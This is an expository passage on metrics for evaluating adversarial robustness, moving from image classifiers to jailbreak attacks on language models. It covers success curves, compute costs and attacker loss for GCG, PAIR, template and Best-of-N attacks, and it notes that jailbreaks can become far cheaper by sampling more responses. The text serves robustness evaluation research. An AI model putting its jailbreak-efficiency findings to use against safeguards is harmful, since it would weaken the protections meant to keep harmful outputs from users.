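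Adding attacks beyond the four in AutoAttack barely lowers the measured robust accuracy of most leading models. In *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) applied 17 attacks to ten of these models. For nine of them, robust accuracy was less than 0.2 percentage points below the AutoAttack figure. The tenth dropped by 0.99 points, from 68.06% to 67.07%, which moved it from third place among the ten to fifth.

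Changing the images had a much larger effect. Xie and colleagues attacked five leading ImageNet models on a million pictures from a collection of captioned web images, using a perturbation size of 4/255. These pictures have no ImageNet labels, so the researchers measured relative robustness, the share of images on which the attack fails to change the model's prediction, right or wrong. Relative robustness fell from more than 59% on ImageNet to less than 19% on the web images.

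The models' ranking also changed. Under the same attack, Swin-L ranked second of the five models on ImageNet and last on the web images, though only about 1.5 points separated the best and worst models on the web images.

Robust accuracy probably fell because many of the web images don't fit any ImageNet class well, so the model's original predictions are uncertain and easy to change. The size of the test set is unlikely to be the cause, since a larger sample of the same kind of image makes an estimate more precise but does not systematically lower it. When Xie and colleagues ran AutoAttack on a random 10,000 of the web images, they got similarly low figures, between 16.3% and 17.6%. The fall is still a useful warning that a robust accuracy figure applies to one kind of image as well as one ε.

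### Why one budget is not enough

Suppose an evaluator tests two classifiers, C and D, on four images each, and both label all four correctly before the attack. The smallest change that fools C is 2/255 for two of the images and 12/255 for the other two. For D, it is 7/255 for all four.

| Budget ε (in 1/255) | Robust accuracy of C | Robust accuracy of D |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 50% | 100% |
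| 8 | 50% | 0% |
| 12 | 0% | 0% |

D looks far more robust than C at ε = 4, but C looks far more robust at ε = 8. The mean and median distances are 7 for both classifiers, so they can't be used to rank the two. C is very easy to fool on half of the images and hard to fool on the rest, while D is moderately hard to fool on all of them. Which is better depends on how large a change a real attacker could make.

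The ranking of real classifiers can also depend on whether they are compared by robust accuracy at a fixed perturbation size or by median distance. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2020) tested 16 models with 15 attacks. Two of its CIFAR-10 models were a network trained to have provable robustness and a network that adds random noise and averages its predictions. Under an attack very similar to PGD, the provable network had the higher robust accuracy at 8/255 (34.3% against 23.5%), but the noisy network had the larger median distance (about 4.6/255 against 4.1/255). The noisy network was also more accurate without an attack (86.1% against 66.3%).

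Dong and colleagues compared the network of Mądry and colleagues with TRADES, a later method that also trains on attacked images. TRADES did better on both of the usual summaries, with higher robust accuracy at 8/255 and a larger median distance. It was still ahead at about 13/255 but behind at about 38/255, a reversal that neither summary shows. This reversal may matter less in practice, because a change of 38 levels is easy to see and could start to obscure what is in the picture.

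### Accuracy curves and smallest distances

Dong and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy against ε, the limit on perturbation size, with attack strength held fixed, instead of reporting accuracy at a single ε. They also plot accuracy against attack strength, meaning the number of steps or queries, since a model that fails after 100 steps resists an attack better than one that fails after 10.

One way to draw the accuracy curve is to repeat an ordinary attack at many values of ε. Another is to use a minimum-norm attack, which looks for the smallest change that fools the classifier on each image. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, describe the two kinds of attack as two versions of one problem. The attacker wants a low loss and also a small change δ, and can fix a limit on one while minimising the other:

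- fixed budget: minimise ℓ(x + δ) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε
- minimum norm: minimise ‖δ‖ subject to the classifier being wrong on x + δ

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the change. The minimum-norm version is harder to solve because a label is either right or wrong, so it provides no gradient to follow. Some attacks avoid this problem by raising and lowering ε as they run. Others add the size of the change to a smooth loss and minimise the sum, which also requires finding a suitable weight for each part.

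Once the evaluator has the smallest distances, the whole accuracy curve follows. Let dᵢ be the smallest distance at which the classifier is wrong on image i, with dᵢ = 0 if it is wrong already. The classifier withstands a budget of ε on that image exactly when dᵢ is greater than ε. Therefore

robust accuracy at ε = share of images with dᵢ > ε = 1 − F(ε)

where F(ε) is the share of images with a distance of at most ε, known as the cumulative distribution of the distances. For C, F is 0 below a distance of 2, 50% from 2 up to 12, and 100% from 12 onwards. The accuracy curve is the same staircase upside down.

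This curve also shows the median and the mean. The median is where the curve falls through 50%. For C, the curve is flat at 50% from 2 to 12, so the median is taken as the midpoint, 7. The mean is the area under the curve, because each of the n images adds a strip of height 1/n and width dᵢ. This area is 7 for both C and D, even though their curves are very different.

An evaluator with only a fixed-budget attack can still estimate each image's distance by trying different values of ε, as Dong and colleagues did with a binary search. Either kind of attack may miss a smaller change that also works, so the measured distances tend to be too large and the robust accuracy curve too high.

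### AttackBench

Some attacks overestimate robustness more than others, and researchers have tested the many published attacks on different models and with different amounts of computation. Cinà and colleagues compared 20 attacks under the same conditions. They collected 102 implementations from six software libraries and the inventors' own code, counting each measure of perturbation size separately. They ran all of the implementations on five CIFAR-10 models, and all but some weak performers on four ImageNet models.

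Each implementation could use at most 2,000 passes through the model per image. A forward pass computes the model's output and a backward pass computes a gradient, so an attack that needs one of each per step gets 1,000 steps. The software counts the passes, stops the attack when they run out and keeps the best adversarial example found. Fixed-budget attacks also have to search for the smallest ε within the same 2,000 passes.

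To score an attack, Cinà and colleagues first build a best curve. For each image they take the smallest distance that any of the tested attacks found, and they draw the accuracy curve from those distances. They then compare areas:

optimality = (ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A*)

In this formula, ρ is the model's accuracy without an attack and ε₀ is the budget at which the best curve reaches zero. A is the area under the attack's own curve up to ε₀, and A* is the area under the best curve. An attack that matches the best distance on every image scores 100%, and one that never succeeds within ε₀ scores zero. The overall score is the average over the models.

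Suppose the best distances for C are the true ones: 2, 2, 12 and 12. Then ρ is 1, ε₀ is 12 and A* is 7. An attack that finds distances of 4, 2 and 12 on the first three images and nothing on the fourth has an area of 7.5, so its optimality is (12 − 7.5) / (12 − 7), or 90%. The 10% shortfall comes entirely from the first image. The failure on the fourth doesn't lower the optimality, because the calculation stops at 12.

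The score also depends heavily on the most resistant image. If the best distance on C's fourth image were 52 and the attack found it, finding 4 instead of 2 on the first image would lower the score by only 1.4 points instead of 10. Cinà and colleagues want a milder penalty on more robust models, since those are harder to attack, but this dependence means a single unusual image can hide poor results on the others.

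They tested four ways of measuring a change. Besides ℓ∞, these were the number of values changed (ℓ0), the sum of the changes (ℓ1) and ordinary straight-line distance (ℓ2). The highest-scoring attacks were:

| Measure of size | Best on CIFAR-10 | Best on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero (98.4%) | σ-zero (99.8%) |
| ℓ1 | PDPGD (93.2%) | APGD (98.0%) |
| ℓ2 | DDN and APGD (92.9%) | DDN (98.6%) |
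| ℓ∞ | Targeted APGD (97.6%) | Targeted APGD (99.2%) |

The RobustBench leaderboard uses AutoAttack, whose two versions of PGD are APGD and its targeted form, so the ℓ∞ results support the leaderboard's choice of attacks. No attack scored 100% on either dataset, which is another reason to combine several.

Comparing the attacks by success rate alone would have missed many of the differences between them. With no limit on the size of the change, both σ-zero and an ℓ0 version of PGD succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image. But the PGD version needed much larger changes, and its optimality was only 66.7%.

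Gaps between implementations of the same attack were often larger than gaps between different attacks. For ℓ1 changes on CIFAR-10, the original code for APGD scored 90.9%, while the version in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a widely used library, scored 25.6%. The library version starts from five random points by default instead of one, so it used up its 2,000 passes before it could search for smaller changes. It still succeeded 98.8% of the time when the size of the change was unlimited. On ImageNet with ℓ∞ changes, two versions of APGD with different default losses scored 97.0% and 39.1%.

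Some attack implementations did not work properly. One attack's original code crashed if any image still had its correct label after the first stage. A library version of the same attack succeeded on only 43% of CIFAR-10 images under ℓ∞, even with no limit on the size of the change. A working attack should reach 100% in that case, since it could replace the whole image.

Optimality ranks attacks, but an evaluator comparing models needs the best curves themselves. If every attack fails to find the same small perturbation that would fool the model, the best curve won't reflect it, so even an attack with 100% optimality can overestimate the model's robustness.

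### Why text has no ε

Researchers have no accepted equivalent of ε for text. Changing every colour value in a photograph by a few levels doesn't change what it shows, so one number can describe a set of harmless changes. Adding "not" to a sentence changes one word but reverses the meaning, while a complete rewording can preserve it. The number of changed words or tokens is therefore easy to count but a poor measure of whether two texts mean the same thing.

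For images, a small ε ensures that the correct label stays the same, so a different answer is clearly an error. Attacks on language models often don't need to keep the text similar. In a jailbreak, the model should refuse the harmful request whatever the attacker adds to it, so the attack counts even if the added text is obvious gibberish.

An evaluator could use the length of the added text as a budget, but this limits the attacker much less than an ε of 8/255 does. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ ways to fill 20 positions, and most of them look nothing like one another. An evaluator could also set an ε on the vectors that represent tokens inside a language model. However, a small change to one of these vectors usually gives a vector that matches no token, so an attacker could not type it into a chat window.

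Evaluators of language models can't draw a standard curve of accuracy against perturbation size, but they can still plot attack success against the attacker's effort.

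## Success as a function of the attacker's effort

A success curve plots the attack success rate (ASR) against the attacker's effort, and a lower curve means a more robust model. To draw one, an evaluator records the step at which each run first succeeds, then calculates the share of instances on which the attack has succeeded by each step. Censored runs, which stop before the attack succeeds, count in the denominator but not as successes.

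For models A and B, the curve rises in steps of 20 percentage points, one each time the attack succeeds on another of the five prompts.

| Steps spent | ASR against A | ASR against B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 0% |
| 10 | 40% | 0% |
| 20 | 60% | 0% |
| 60 | 60% | 20% |
| 70 | 60% | 40% |
| 80 | 60% | 60% |
| 90 | 60% | 80% |
| 100 | 60% | 80% |

From step 5 to step 79, the ASR is higher against A. The two rates are equal from step 80 to step 89, and from step 90 onwards the ASR is higher against B. The final ASRs, 60% against A and 80% against B, therefore come from the only part of the curves where B looks less robust.

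An evaluator can use a curve of success rate against optimisation steps to find the success rate after a given number of steps, or the number of steps needed to reach a given success rate. Hansen and colleagues point out that, on a logarithmic effort scale, a curve that lies a fixed distance to the right of another means that the attack takes a constant multiple of the steps, such as five times as many, to reach any given success rate.

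To draw the curve, the evaluator has to test the model at every step, or at least many of them. *AdversariaLLM* does this by default. But with a language model, each test is another chance for the judge to make a mistake, so the curve can rise even if the attack achieves nothing. The loss threshold in the example of A and B avoids this problem because it needs no judge.

### Summaries of the curve

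To rank A and B when their curves cross, an evaluator has to reduce each curve to a single number. Four common summaries all make B look harder to attack than A, although B has the higher final ASR.

| Summary, with a budget of 100 steps | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Final ASR | 60% | 80% |
| Steps to succeed on at least half the prompts | 20 | 80 |
| Mean steps, counting censored runs as 100 | 47 | 80 |
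| Area under the curve, as a share of the maximum | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Expected running time, in steps per success | 78.3 | 100 |

The effort needed to reach a chosen success rate is the easiest of these to explain. To reach 50% on five prompts, the attack must succeed on at least three, and the third success came at step 20 against A and step 80 against B. It doesn't matter how long the censored runs would have taken, as long as the curve reaches the chosen rate. But the chosen rate can change which one looks more robust. At a rate of 80%, the attack on B needed 90 steps and the attack on A never got that far, so A would look more robust.

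The mean number of steps uses every run, so the evaluator must decide how to treat the censored ones. Leaving them out is a mistake, because it removes the instances on which the model held up best. The successful runs against A took 11.7 steps on average. If the attack on prompt 3 had also failed, that average would be 7.5, and A would look easier to break even though it was more robust. Evaluators usually count each censored run as the full budget, which gives a mean of (5 + 10 + 20 + 100 + 100) / 5 = 47 for A and 80 for B.

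The area under the success curve contains the same information. A prompt that falls at step t adds a strip to the area that runs from t to the end of the budget, so

area as a share of the maximum = 1 − (mean steps / budget)

For A this is 1 − 47/100 = 0.53. A large area means that the attack succeeded early and often.

*Helpful to a Fault* uses nearly the same quantity for attacks on AI agents, under the name restricted mean jailbreak discovery (RMJD). Let D(s) be the probability that at least one of the first s attack strategies works. With a limit of S strategies,

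RMJD = D(1) + D(2) + … + D(S)

The limit in that study was ten strategies, so RMJD would be 10 if the first strategy always succeeded against an agent and 0 if no strategy ever did. Applied to steps instead of strategies, the formula gives 53.6 for A and 20.8 for B. These are slightly above the areas of 53 and 20 because the sum includes the step on which each success happens.

RMJD is useful when two models end with the same ASR but one breaks sooner. It added little in the study, because the five agents ranked in the same order however many strategies the attacker tried, with Qwen3-Next the easiest to misuse and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the hardest. The number of strategies was also a rather imprecise measure of effort, since one strategy could involve up to ten turns of conversation.

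Both the mean and the area depend on the budget. Suppose the evaluator had allowed 200 steps, the attack on B's last prompt had succeeded at step 110, and A's two failed runs had made no further progress. This is plausible, since B's last run ended just short of the threshold and A's two failed runs ended far from it. The mean would then be 87 steps for A and 82 for B, which reverses the ranking.

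### Expected running time

Hansen and colleagues use a summary from the testing of optimisation algorithms that charges the attacker for failed runs:

expected running time = steps spent on all runs / number of successes

The runs against A took 235 steps in total and produced three successes, or 78.3 steps per success. The runs against B took 400 steps and produced four, or 100 steps per success.

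This number estimates how long it would take to get one success by starting the attack again after every failure. If p is the success rate of a run, it can also be written as

mean length of successful runs + ((1 − p) / p) × mean length of failed runs

For A, most of the effort goes into failed runs (66.7 steps, compared with 11.7 in successful runs). For B, 75 steps go into successful runs and 25 into failed ones.

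The result therefore depends heavily on when the evaluator stops an unsuccessful run. With a budget of 200 steps and no further successes against either model, the expected running time would be 145 steps for A and 125 for B, so A would look harder to attack. Hansen and colleagues acknowledge this dependence but say it can be an advantage if the stopping rule is a relevant part of the method.

The stopping point matters in a robustness evaluation because a real attacker can choose when to stop. Someone attacking A would do best to abandon each run after 10 steps, which gives two successes for 45 steps, or 22.5 steps per success. Against B, the best stopping point is 90 steps, which gives 97.5 steps per success. An attacker who stops at the best point for each model therefore needs more than four times as many steps per success on B as on A. Reporting the lowest expected running time over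 all stopping points would remove most of the arbitrariness, but an evaluator should choose the stopping point on different prompts from those used to measure the result.

Hansen and colleagues also assume that the runs are repetitions of essentially the same problem, and warn that one much harder instance can dominate the average. Harmful requests are different problems, and an attacker who wants an answer to prompt 4 gains nothing from a quick success on prompt 1. An average over prompts therefore describes an attacker who would be satisfied with any of the five answers.

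### Units of effort

Steps are a reasonable unit for comparing models under the same attack, but a poor one for comparing attacks, because the computation per step varies from one attack to another. Beyer and colleagues measured this computation for several attacks on Llama 3.1 8B by counting floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are individual additions and multiplications. A step of GCG took about 3.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs. A step of AutoDAN, which mutates and recombines whole prompts, took about five times as many, and a step of PAIR took less than a third as many.

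An evaluator can also count queries, or how many times the attack runs the model. This suits attacks on a commercial service, which may charge for queries or limit them. But computing the loss on a short text takes much less work than writing a long response, and each counts as one query. A count of forward passes also leaves out the gradient computations that GCG relies on.

Elapsed time is closer to what an attacker experiences, but it depends on the hardware and the quality of the code. For this reason, Hansen and colleagues count evaluations of the loss function instead.

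FLOPs don't depend on the hardware. A common approximation for a forward pass through a language model is

FLOPs ≈ 2 × number of parameters × number of tokens

and a backward pass takes about twice as many. For a model with 7 billion parameters and a text of 100 tokens, a forward pass takes 1.4 × 10¹² FLOPs, or 1.4 TFLOPs. If GCG tries 128 candidates at each step, the candidates alone take about 180 TFLOPs.

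However, the same number of FLOPs can take different amounts of time. Beyer and colleagues note that software for generating text is usually highly optimised, so FLOPs spent on generation tend to take less time than others, provided the attacker generates many responses at once. FLOP counts are also easy to get wrong. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) adjusted some of their plots by hand because the code that estimated FLOPs had a bug.

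*AdversariaLLM* records queries, time and FLOPs for every attack, so evaluators can check whether a conclusion holds for all three measures. None of these measures includes the human work of designing an attack, or the risk that a company will notice the attempts and close the attacker's account.

### Search cost and sampling cost

*AdversariaLLM* also separates the compute used to find an attack text from the compute used to sample the model's responses to it. Best-of-N, which makes small random changes to a prompt and collects a response to each version, uses almost all its compute on sampling, while GCG uses almost all of its compute on search. A single total would hide this difference, which matters if an attacker can search on one machine but has to pay someone else for the responses.

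Beyer and colleagues found that the usual split of computation between optimisation and sampling is very inefficient for GCG. Generating a 256-token response from Llama 3.1 8B takes about 3.8 × 10¹² FLOPs, and one GCG step takes about as much computation as 87 such responses. (Another of their tables gives 92.) In the standard evaluation, GCG samples only one response, which accounts for less than 0.01% of the computation.

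Sampling 50 responses takes less compute than one extra GCG step, yet sampling 50 instead of one more than doubled the ASR on Llama 3.1 8B. A single GCG step could not plausibly raise the ASR that much on its own.

Beyer and colleagues then looked for the least computation that would match the success of the standard evaluation. They stored every intermediate text from each attack, sampled responses to all of them, and calculated what different divisions of the budget between search and sampling would have achieved. Sampling 100 to 200 responses and searching much less was usually best, and in some cases this reduced the total computation by a factor of about 100 with the same models and search algorithms. The amount of computation an attack appears to need therefore depends on how well the evaluator has divided it, and an inefficient division makes the model look more robust than it is.

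Collecting a response at every step also raises the success curve even if the attack text never improves, so a rising curve doesn't by itself show that the search is working. To check whether the search improved the text, Beyer and colleagues compared the text from each step with the text from the first step, using the same number of responses for both. GCG's texts did improve as the search went on. The texts from AutoDAN and from BEAST, an attack that builds up its text one token at a time, each improved on only one of the four models.

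### Risk-compute curves

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, draw success curves with computation on the horizontal axis, so that very different attacks share one scale. Their "risk" is the ASR. For a limit of λ steps, they define

R(λ) = share of runs that succeed within λ steps

C(λ) = mean FLOPs per run up to step λ, where each run stops at its first success

The risk-compute curve plots R(λ) against C(λ) as λ increases. C(λ) is smaller than the budget an attacker would have to set aside for each prompt, because it is a mean that includes runs that stopped early. The attack on A reaches 60% at λ = 20 steps. If every step uses one unit of compute, the mean compute used by then is (5 + 10 + 20 + 20 + 20) / 5 = 15 units. The attack on B reaches 60% at λ = 80 steps, with a mean of 74 units.

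Ehghaghi and colleagues reduce each curve to two numbers. Compute to 50% risk is the smallest C(λ) at which R(λ) is at least 50%, and they set it to infinity if the attack never gets there. A higher value means a more robust model. Average efficiency is

AE = area under the risk-compute curve / C(λ_max)

where λ_max is the largest number of steps allowed. A higher value means a less robust model. On the example, AE is about 0.48 for A and 0.10 for B.

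This formula gives an average success rate, which has no units. The paper's results are in risk per TFLOP, so they seem to involve a further division by computation. An AE in those units is higher when an attack succeeds more often or uses less computation.

Compute to 50% risk and average efficiency (AE) are meant to complement each other. On one version of Tulu 3, an open 8-billion-parameter model, neither GCG nor PAIR reached 50%, so compute to 50% risk was infinite for both, but PAIR's AE was seven times as high as GCG's. AE can also be misleading on its own. When Ehghaghi and colleagues optimised GCG texts on the tiny Qwen2.5 0.5B and tried them on Qwen3-8B, the ASR levelled off at 15%, compared with 73% for GCG run directly on Qwen2.5 7B. The transferred attack still had the higher AE, at 4.9 per thousand TFLOPs compared with 1.3, because the search took so little compute.

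### What changes with model size and safety training

Ehghaghi and colleagues tested ten models on 200 harmful requests, with ten random seeds for each combination of model and attack. Besides GCG and PAIR, they used JailBroken, which wraps the request in one of eight ready-made templates at each step. They used Llama 3.1 8B to judge the responses.

| Model | Compute to 50% risk, GCG (TFLOPs) | Compute to 50% risk, templates (TFLOPs) | ASR, GCG | ASR, templates |
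|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20.0 | 8.2 | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 173.7 | 13.4 | 81% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 399.7 | 22.8 | 73% | 94% |
| Qwen3-4B | not reached | 21.2 | 36% | 86% |
| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 189.0 | 24.5 | 67% | 83% |

The compute needed to reach 50% risk rose 20-fold from the smallest Qwen2.5 model to the largest under GCG, but only 2.8-fold under the templates. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that model size protects well against attacks that need a lot of compute but poorly against those that need little.

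Most of the 20-fold rise probably reflects model size rather than resistance to attack. The largest model is about 15 times the size of the smallest, and a forward pass takes about 15 times as much computation. An attack that needed the same number of steps on both would therefore use about 15 times as much computation on the larger one. Howe and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, trained as classifiers, took similar numbers of attack steps to break. When they compare the computation used by attacks across model sizes, they divide it by the computation used to pretrain each model, which removes some of the automatic advantage of being large.

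Another problem with the template results is that Ehghaghi and colleagues count the judge's compute in every step, and the judge has 8 billion parameters whatever the size of the model under attack. By their formula and token counts, a single verdict takes at least 29 TFLOPs, while a reply from the 0.5B model takes about 0.25. Nearly all the compute counted for a template attack on a small model would then go to judging, which an attacker who can read the reply doesn't need. The 29 TFLOPs for one verdict is also more than the 8.2 reported for the whole attack. The absolute compute figures for templates therefore look unreliable, although the high success rates don't depend on them.

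Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, a version of Qwen3-4B with extra safety training, was more robust than the original to some attacks but less robust to GCG. Under the templates, safety training slightly raised the compute needed to reach 50% risk, from 21.2 to 24.5 TFLOPs. Under PAIR, it raised this from 31.3 to 44.8 TFLOPs and cut the ASR from 98% to 75%, although the original model was more robust at low compute. GCG reached 50% risk on the safety-trained model after 189 TFLOPs but never on the original, which was more robust at every level of compute.

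Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that this happened because the safety training used harmful requests in ordinary language, while GCG produces strings of tokens unlike anything in that training. This would explain why the training did not help against GCG, but not obviously why it made the model more vulnerable. The ASRs alone would have shown the reversal under GCG, but the curves were more informative for PAIR, because measuring ASR at a single budget would have hidden the crossing.

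All these results come from runs of at most ten steps. That is a normal length for PAIR or the templates, but GCG usually runs for 250 or 500 steps. GCG replaces one token at a time, so after ten steps about half of its 20 starting tokens are still in place. With 128 candidates per step, it tried at most 1,280 texts in a run, compared with 256,000 in the original version. "Not reached" for Qwen3-4B means only that GCG did not succeed on half the requests within ten steps. The two Qwen3 curves could easily cross later, as those for A and B do.

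### Attack compute against defence compute

Defenders can use computation too, mainly by training a model on attacked examples. Howe and colleagues measured how much this increases the computation an attacker needs. They turned Pythia, a family of open language models, into classifiers with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. One task was to recognise spam, where an attack succeeds if the model gives the wrong label, so no judge is needed. In each round of training, they attacked some examples with GCG and trained the model on a mixture of attacked and ordinary ones.

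Adversarial training that used a hundred-thousandth of a spam classifier's pretraining compute made it much more robust. An attack using a millionth of the pretraining compute succeeded on about half the examples before this training and on fewer than 10% afterwards.

To see which side gains as both spend more, Howe and colleagues fixed a target ASR of 2% and plotted the attack compute needed to reach it against the compute spent on adversarial training. Both scales are logarithmic, so the slope s of a line means that

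attack compute needed ∝ (defence compute)ˢ

With a slope of 1, doubling the defence compute would force the attacker to use twice as much compute to reach the same ASR. The slopes were below 1 for every model size. With a slope of 0.5, for example, quadrupling the defence compute would only double the compute the attacker needs. If both sides doubled their compute, the ASR would rise.

The lines shifted in the defender's favour as models got larger. Howe and colleagues argue that if this trend continues, attacking a sufficiently large model could eventually take more effort than defending it, though this projects beyond the sizes they tested. The slopes were worse for the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training.

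The defender's compute and the attacker's compute are not quite equivalent, because the defender trains a model once and the attacker has to run GCG separately on each example. An attacker targeting thousands of inputs might therefore need much more compute than the slope suggests. Also, a 2% success rate requires breaking only the most vulnerable example in 50, and the compute needed to break half of the examples could grow at a different rate.

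### Whether raising the cost counts as a defence

Researchers disagree about whether a defence can count as successful if it only makes a model harder to break. Ehghaghi and colleagues think it can. They borrow the idea of a work factor from computer security, where people rate a system by how much computation an attacker needs to break it. Real attackers have limited resources and choose attacks that are worth the effort, so a defence only needs to require enough effort to deter them. On this view, a defence that quadruples the number of GCG runs needed per success is a real improvement, even if every request eventually gets through.

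Critics reply that an attacker will use whichever method takes the least effort, so making one attack harder achieves little if another still works. On Qwen2.5 7B, for example, GCG needed about 400 TFLOPs to succeed on half the requests, but the templates succeeded on 94% of them without any search. An average over requests can also hide those that take little computation to break. Under the template attack, Qwen3-4B-SafeRL took about five times as much computation to break on harassment and bullying as on cybercrime.

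The measured effort is also only an upper limit on what an attacker needs, because someone may find a more efficient attack. Beyer and colleagues reduced the effort required for some attacks by a factor of about 100 just by sampling more responses. Nasr and colleagues designed attacks for each of twelve defences and broke most of them. Ehghaghi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try attacks tailored to each defence.

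Attackers can also share the effort. Once someone has found a text that works, others can copy it without repeating the search, and Zou and colleagues designed GCG partly to find texts that work on many requests and several models. The relevant measure may then be the effort needed for the first success, divided by the number of people who use the text.

The absolute size of the attacker's effort also matters. Ehghaghi and colleagues report that their GCG runs took between 3 and 10 hours on a single graphics processor for 200 requests, depending on model size, or about one to three minutes per request. Increasing the time per request from one minute to 20 is unlikely to deter a serious attacker, whereas the work factor of a good cipher is supposed to be beyond any attacker's means.

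Requiring more effort from the attacker is a stronger defence when the attacker has to query a company's own service. Extra computation on a private machine takes only money and time, but each extra query to a monitored service gives the company another chance to notice the attack and block it. A defence that raised the number of queries needed from 10 to 200 could therefore be valuable, even if the same 20-fold increase in FLOPs would hardly matter to someone who had downloaded the model.

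## Attacker loss as a measure of progress

A success curve stays at zero until an attack first succeeds, however close the attack has come, while the loss trajectory shows progress at every step. If two attacks both have a success rate of 0%, but one has raised the probability of the target response from one in a million to one in ten, only the loss shows the difference.

### Reading the loss as a probability

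The token-forcing loss L is minus the log-probability of the target response, summed over its tokens, so

probability of the target = exp(−L)

At a loss of 2.3, the model would produce the target in about 10% of samples, and at 4.6 in about 1%. At a loss of L, an attacker would need exp(L) samples on average to see the target once, or about 10 and 100 samples in these two cases.

Every reduction of 0.69 (the logarithm of 2) in the loss doubles the probability of the target, so differences in the loss are easy to interpret. Ratios of losses lack a consistent meaning, as Hansen and colleagues argue. Halving the loss from 4.6 to 2.3 makes the target ten times as likely, but halving it from 0.2 to 0.1 only raises its probability from 82% to 90%.

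This reading holds only if the model samples from its unaltered probabilities. Many evaluations use greedy decoding instead, in which the model always writes its most likely next token. A loss below 0.69 guarantees the target under greedy decoding, since the whole target can't have a probability above 50% unless every token in it does. But greedy decoding can also produce the target when the loss is high. If each token in a 20-token target has a probability of 60%, the loss is 10.2 and sampling would produce the target about once in 27,000 tries, while greedy decoding would produce it every time.

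Many programs report the mean loss per token instead of the sum, and papers don't always specify which one they report. In the example of A and B, the threshold of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of 61% if the loss is a sum. If the loss is a mean over ten tokens, the sum is 5 and the probability is 0.7%.

Zou and colleagues define the loss as a sum over tokens, but the losses they report are almost certainly means. When they tried to make Llama 2 produce exact strings, GCG succeeded on 57% of them, with an average loss of 0.3. If that loss were a sum, and assuming greedy decoding, each failure would have a loss of at least 0.69, so the 43% that failed would be enough to bring the average to 0.3. Every success would then need a loss of almost exactly zero, and every failure a loss close to that minimum. The strings had 16 tokens on average. At that length, a mean loss of 2.3 is a sum of about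 37, which gives the target a probability of about one in 10¹⁶, whereas a summed loss of 2.3 would give it about one in ten.

For a single target, summed loss and mean loss per token rank attacks the same way, because the sum is the mean times the number of tokens. The rankings can differ when an evaluator averages over targets of different lengths. Suppose attack X ends with summed losses of 1 on a 5-token target and 8 on a 20-token target, while attack Y ends with 3 and 5. Y has the lower average sum (4 against 4.5), but X has the lower average loss per token (0.30 against 0.43).

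### Turning a trajectory into a number

Suppose an attack's current loss at steps 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 is 4.0, 4.4, 2.5, 2.9 and 2.6. Its best-so-far loss, the lowest so far at each of these steps, is 4.0, 4.0, 2.5, 2.5 and 2.5. The current loss shows how the search behaves, including when it moves to a worse text, while the best-so-far loss shows how good the attacker's best text would be by that step if they had saved every text.

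The loss has to be measured on text that someone could type. *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* (Geisler, Wollschläger et al., 2024) adapts PGD to language models by searching over mixtures of tokens. A mixture can have a low loss even if no real text does, so at every step the attack converts the mixture to ordinary tokens, recomputes the loss and keeps the text with the lowest loss so far.

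The simplest summary is the best-so-far loss at a fixed budget. Every run has one, so no runs are censored. However, the result can depend on how an evaluator averages the losses. After 100 steps, the mean loss is 1.48 for A and 0.44 for B, so A looks more robust. The median loss is 0.2 for A and 0.4 for B, so B looks more robust by that measure. The mean loss also does not convert to the mean target probability. Converting A's mean loss of 1.48 gives a probability of 23%, but the mean of A's five target probabilities is 54%.

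An evaluator can instead count the steps an attack needs to reach a fixed loss. Hansen and colleagues suggest taking that loss from a reference algorithm. For example, an evaluator could run GCG first and set targets at the losses it takes 50, 100 and 500 steps on average to reach. People usually find it easier to pick a sensible number of steps than a sensible loss, though the targets then depend on the reference algorithm. For runs that never reach the target, Hansen and colleagues would allow the final loss as a substitute, but only for ranking. They also recommend a final target beyond which progress doesn't count. With token-forcing loss, this would stop an attack from winning just because it reached a target probability of 99.99% when another reached 99.9%.

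A third summary, the area over the convergence curve, uses the whole trajectory. *Explainable Benchmarking for Iterative Optimization Heuristics* (2024) gives a formula equivalent to

area = average over all steps of (ub − yᵢ) / (ub − lb)

where yᵢ is the best-so-far loss at step i, and lb and ub are lower and upper bounds chosen by the evaluator. Losses outside the bounds count as equal to the nearer bound. The area is 0 if the loss never gets below ub and 1 if it is at lb from the start, so a larger area means a more effective attack.

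Each success curve depends on one loss threshold. The area over the convergence curve is the average of the areas under the success curves for all thresholds between lb and ub. López-Ibáñez, Vermetten and colleagues (2024) recommend it as a simpler way to calculate performance over all budgets in *Using the Empirical Attainment Function for Analyzing Single-objective Black-box Optimization Algorithms*.

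*Pareto-Optimal Anytime Algorithms via Bayesian Racing* (2026) points out that a search that starts fast and then stagnates can have the same area under its loss curve as one that starts slowly and keeps improving. The area also depends on the scale of the loss. For example, suppose two runs of 100 steps both start at a loss of 4. Run P drops to 2 after 20 steps and stays there. Run Q stays at 4 for 60 steps and then drops to 0.01.

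| Scale and bounds | Area for P | Area for Q |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scale, 0 to 4 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary scale, 1 to 4 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Logarithmic scale, 0.01 to 4 | 0.09 | 0.40 |

Comparing runs P and Q by area can put either one ahead or produce a tie, depending on choices that have nothing to do with the attacks. At step 100, the target probability is 14% for P and 99% for Q, a difference most evaluators would want to know about. It is therefore better to report the curve as well as the area.

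### What the trajectory adds to the success rate

Attacker loss can distinguish between attacks with the same success rate, as it did for the two older methods that never succeeded in the exact-string test on Vicuna. Two attacks that succeed on every prompt can also differ in how quickly the loss falls and how far below the threshold it goes.

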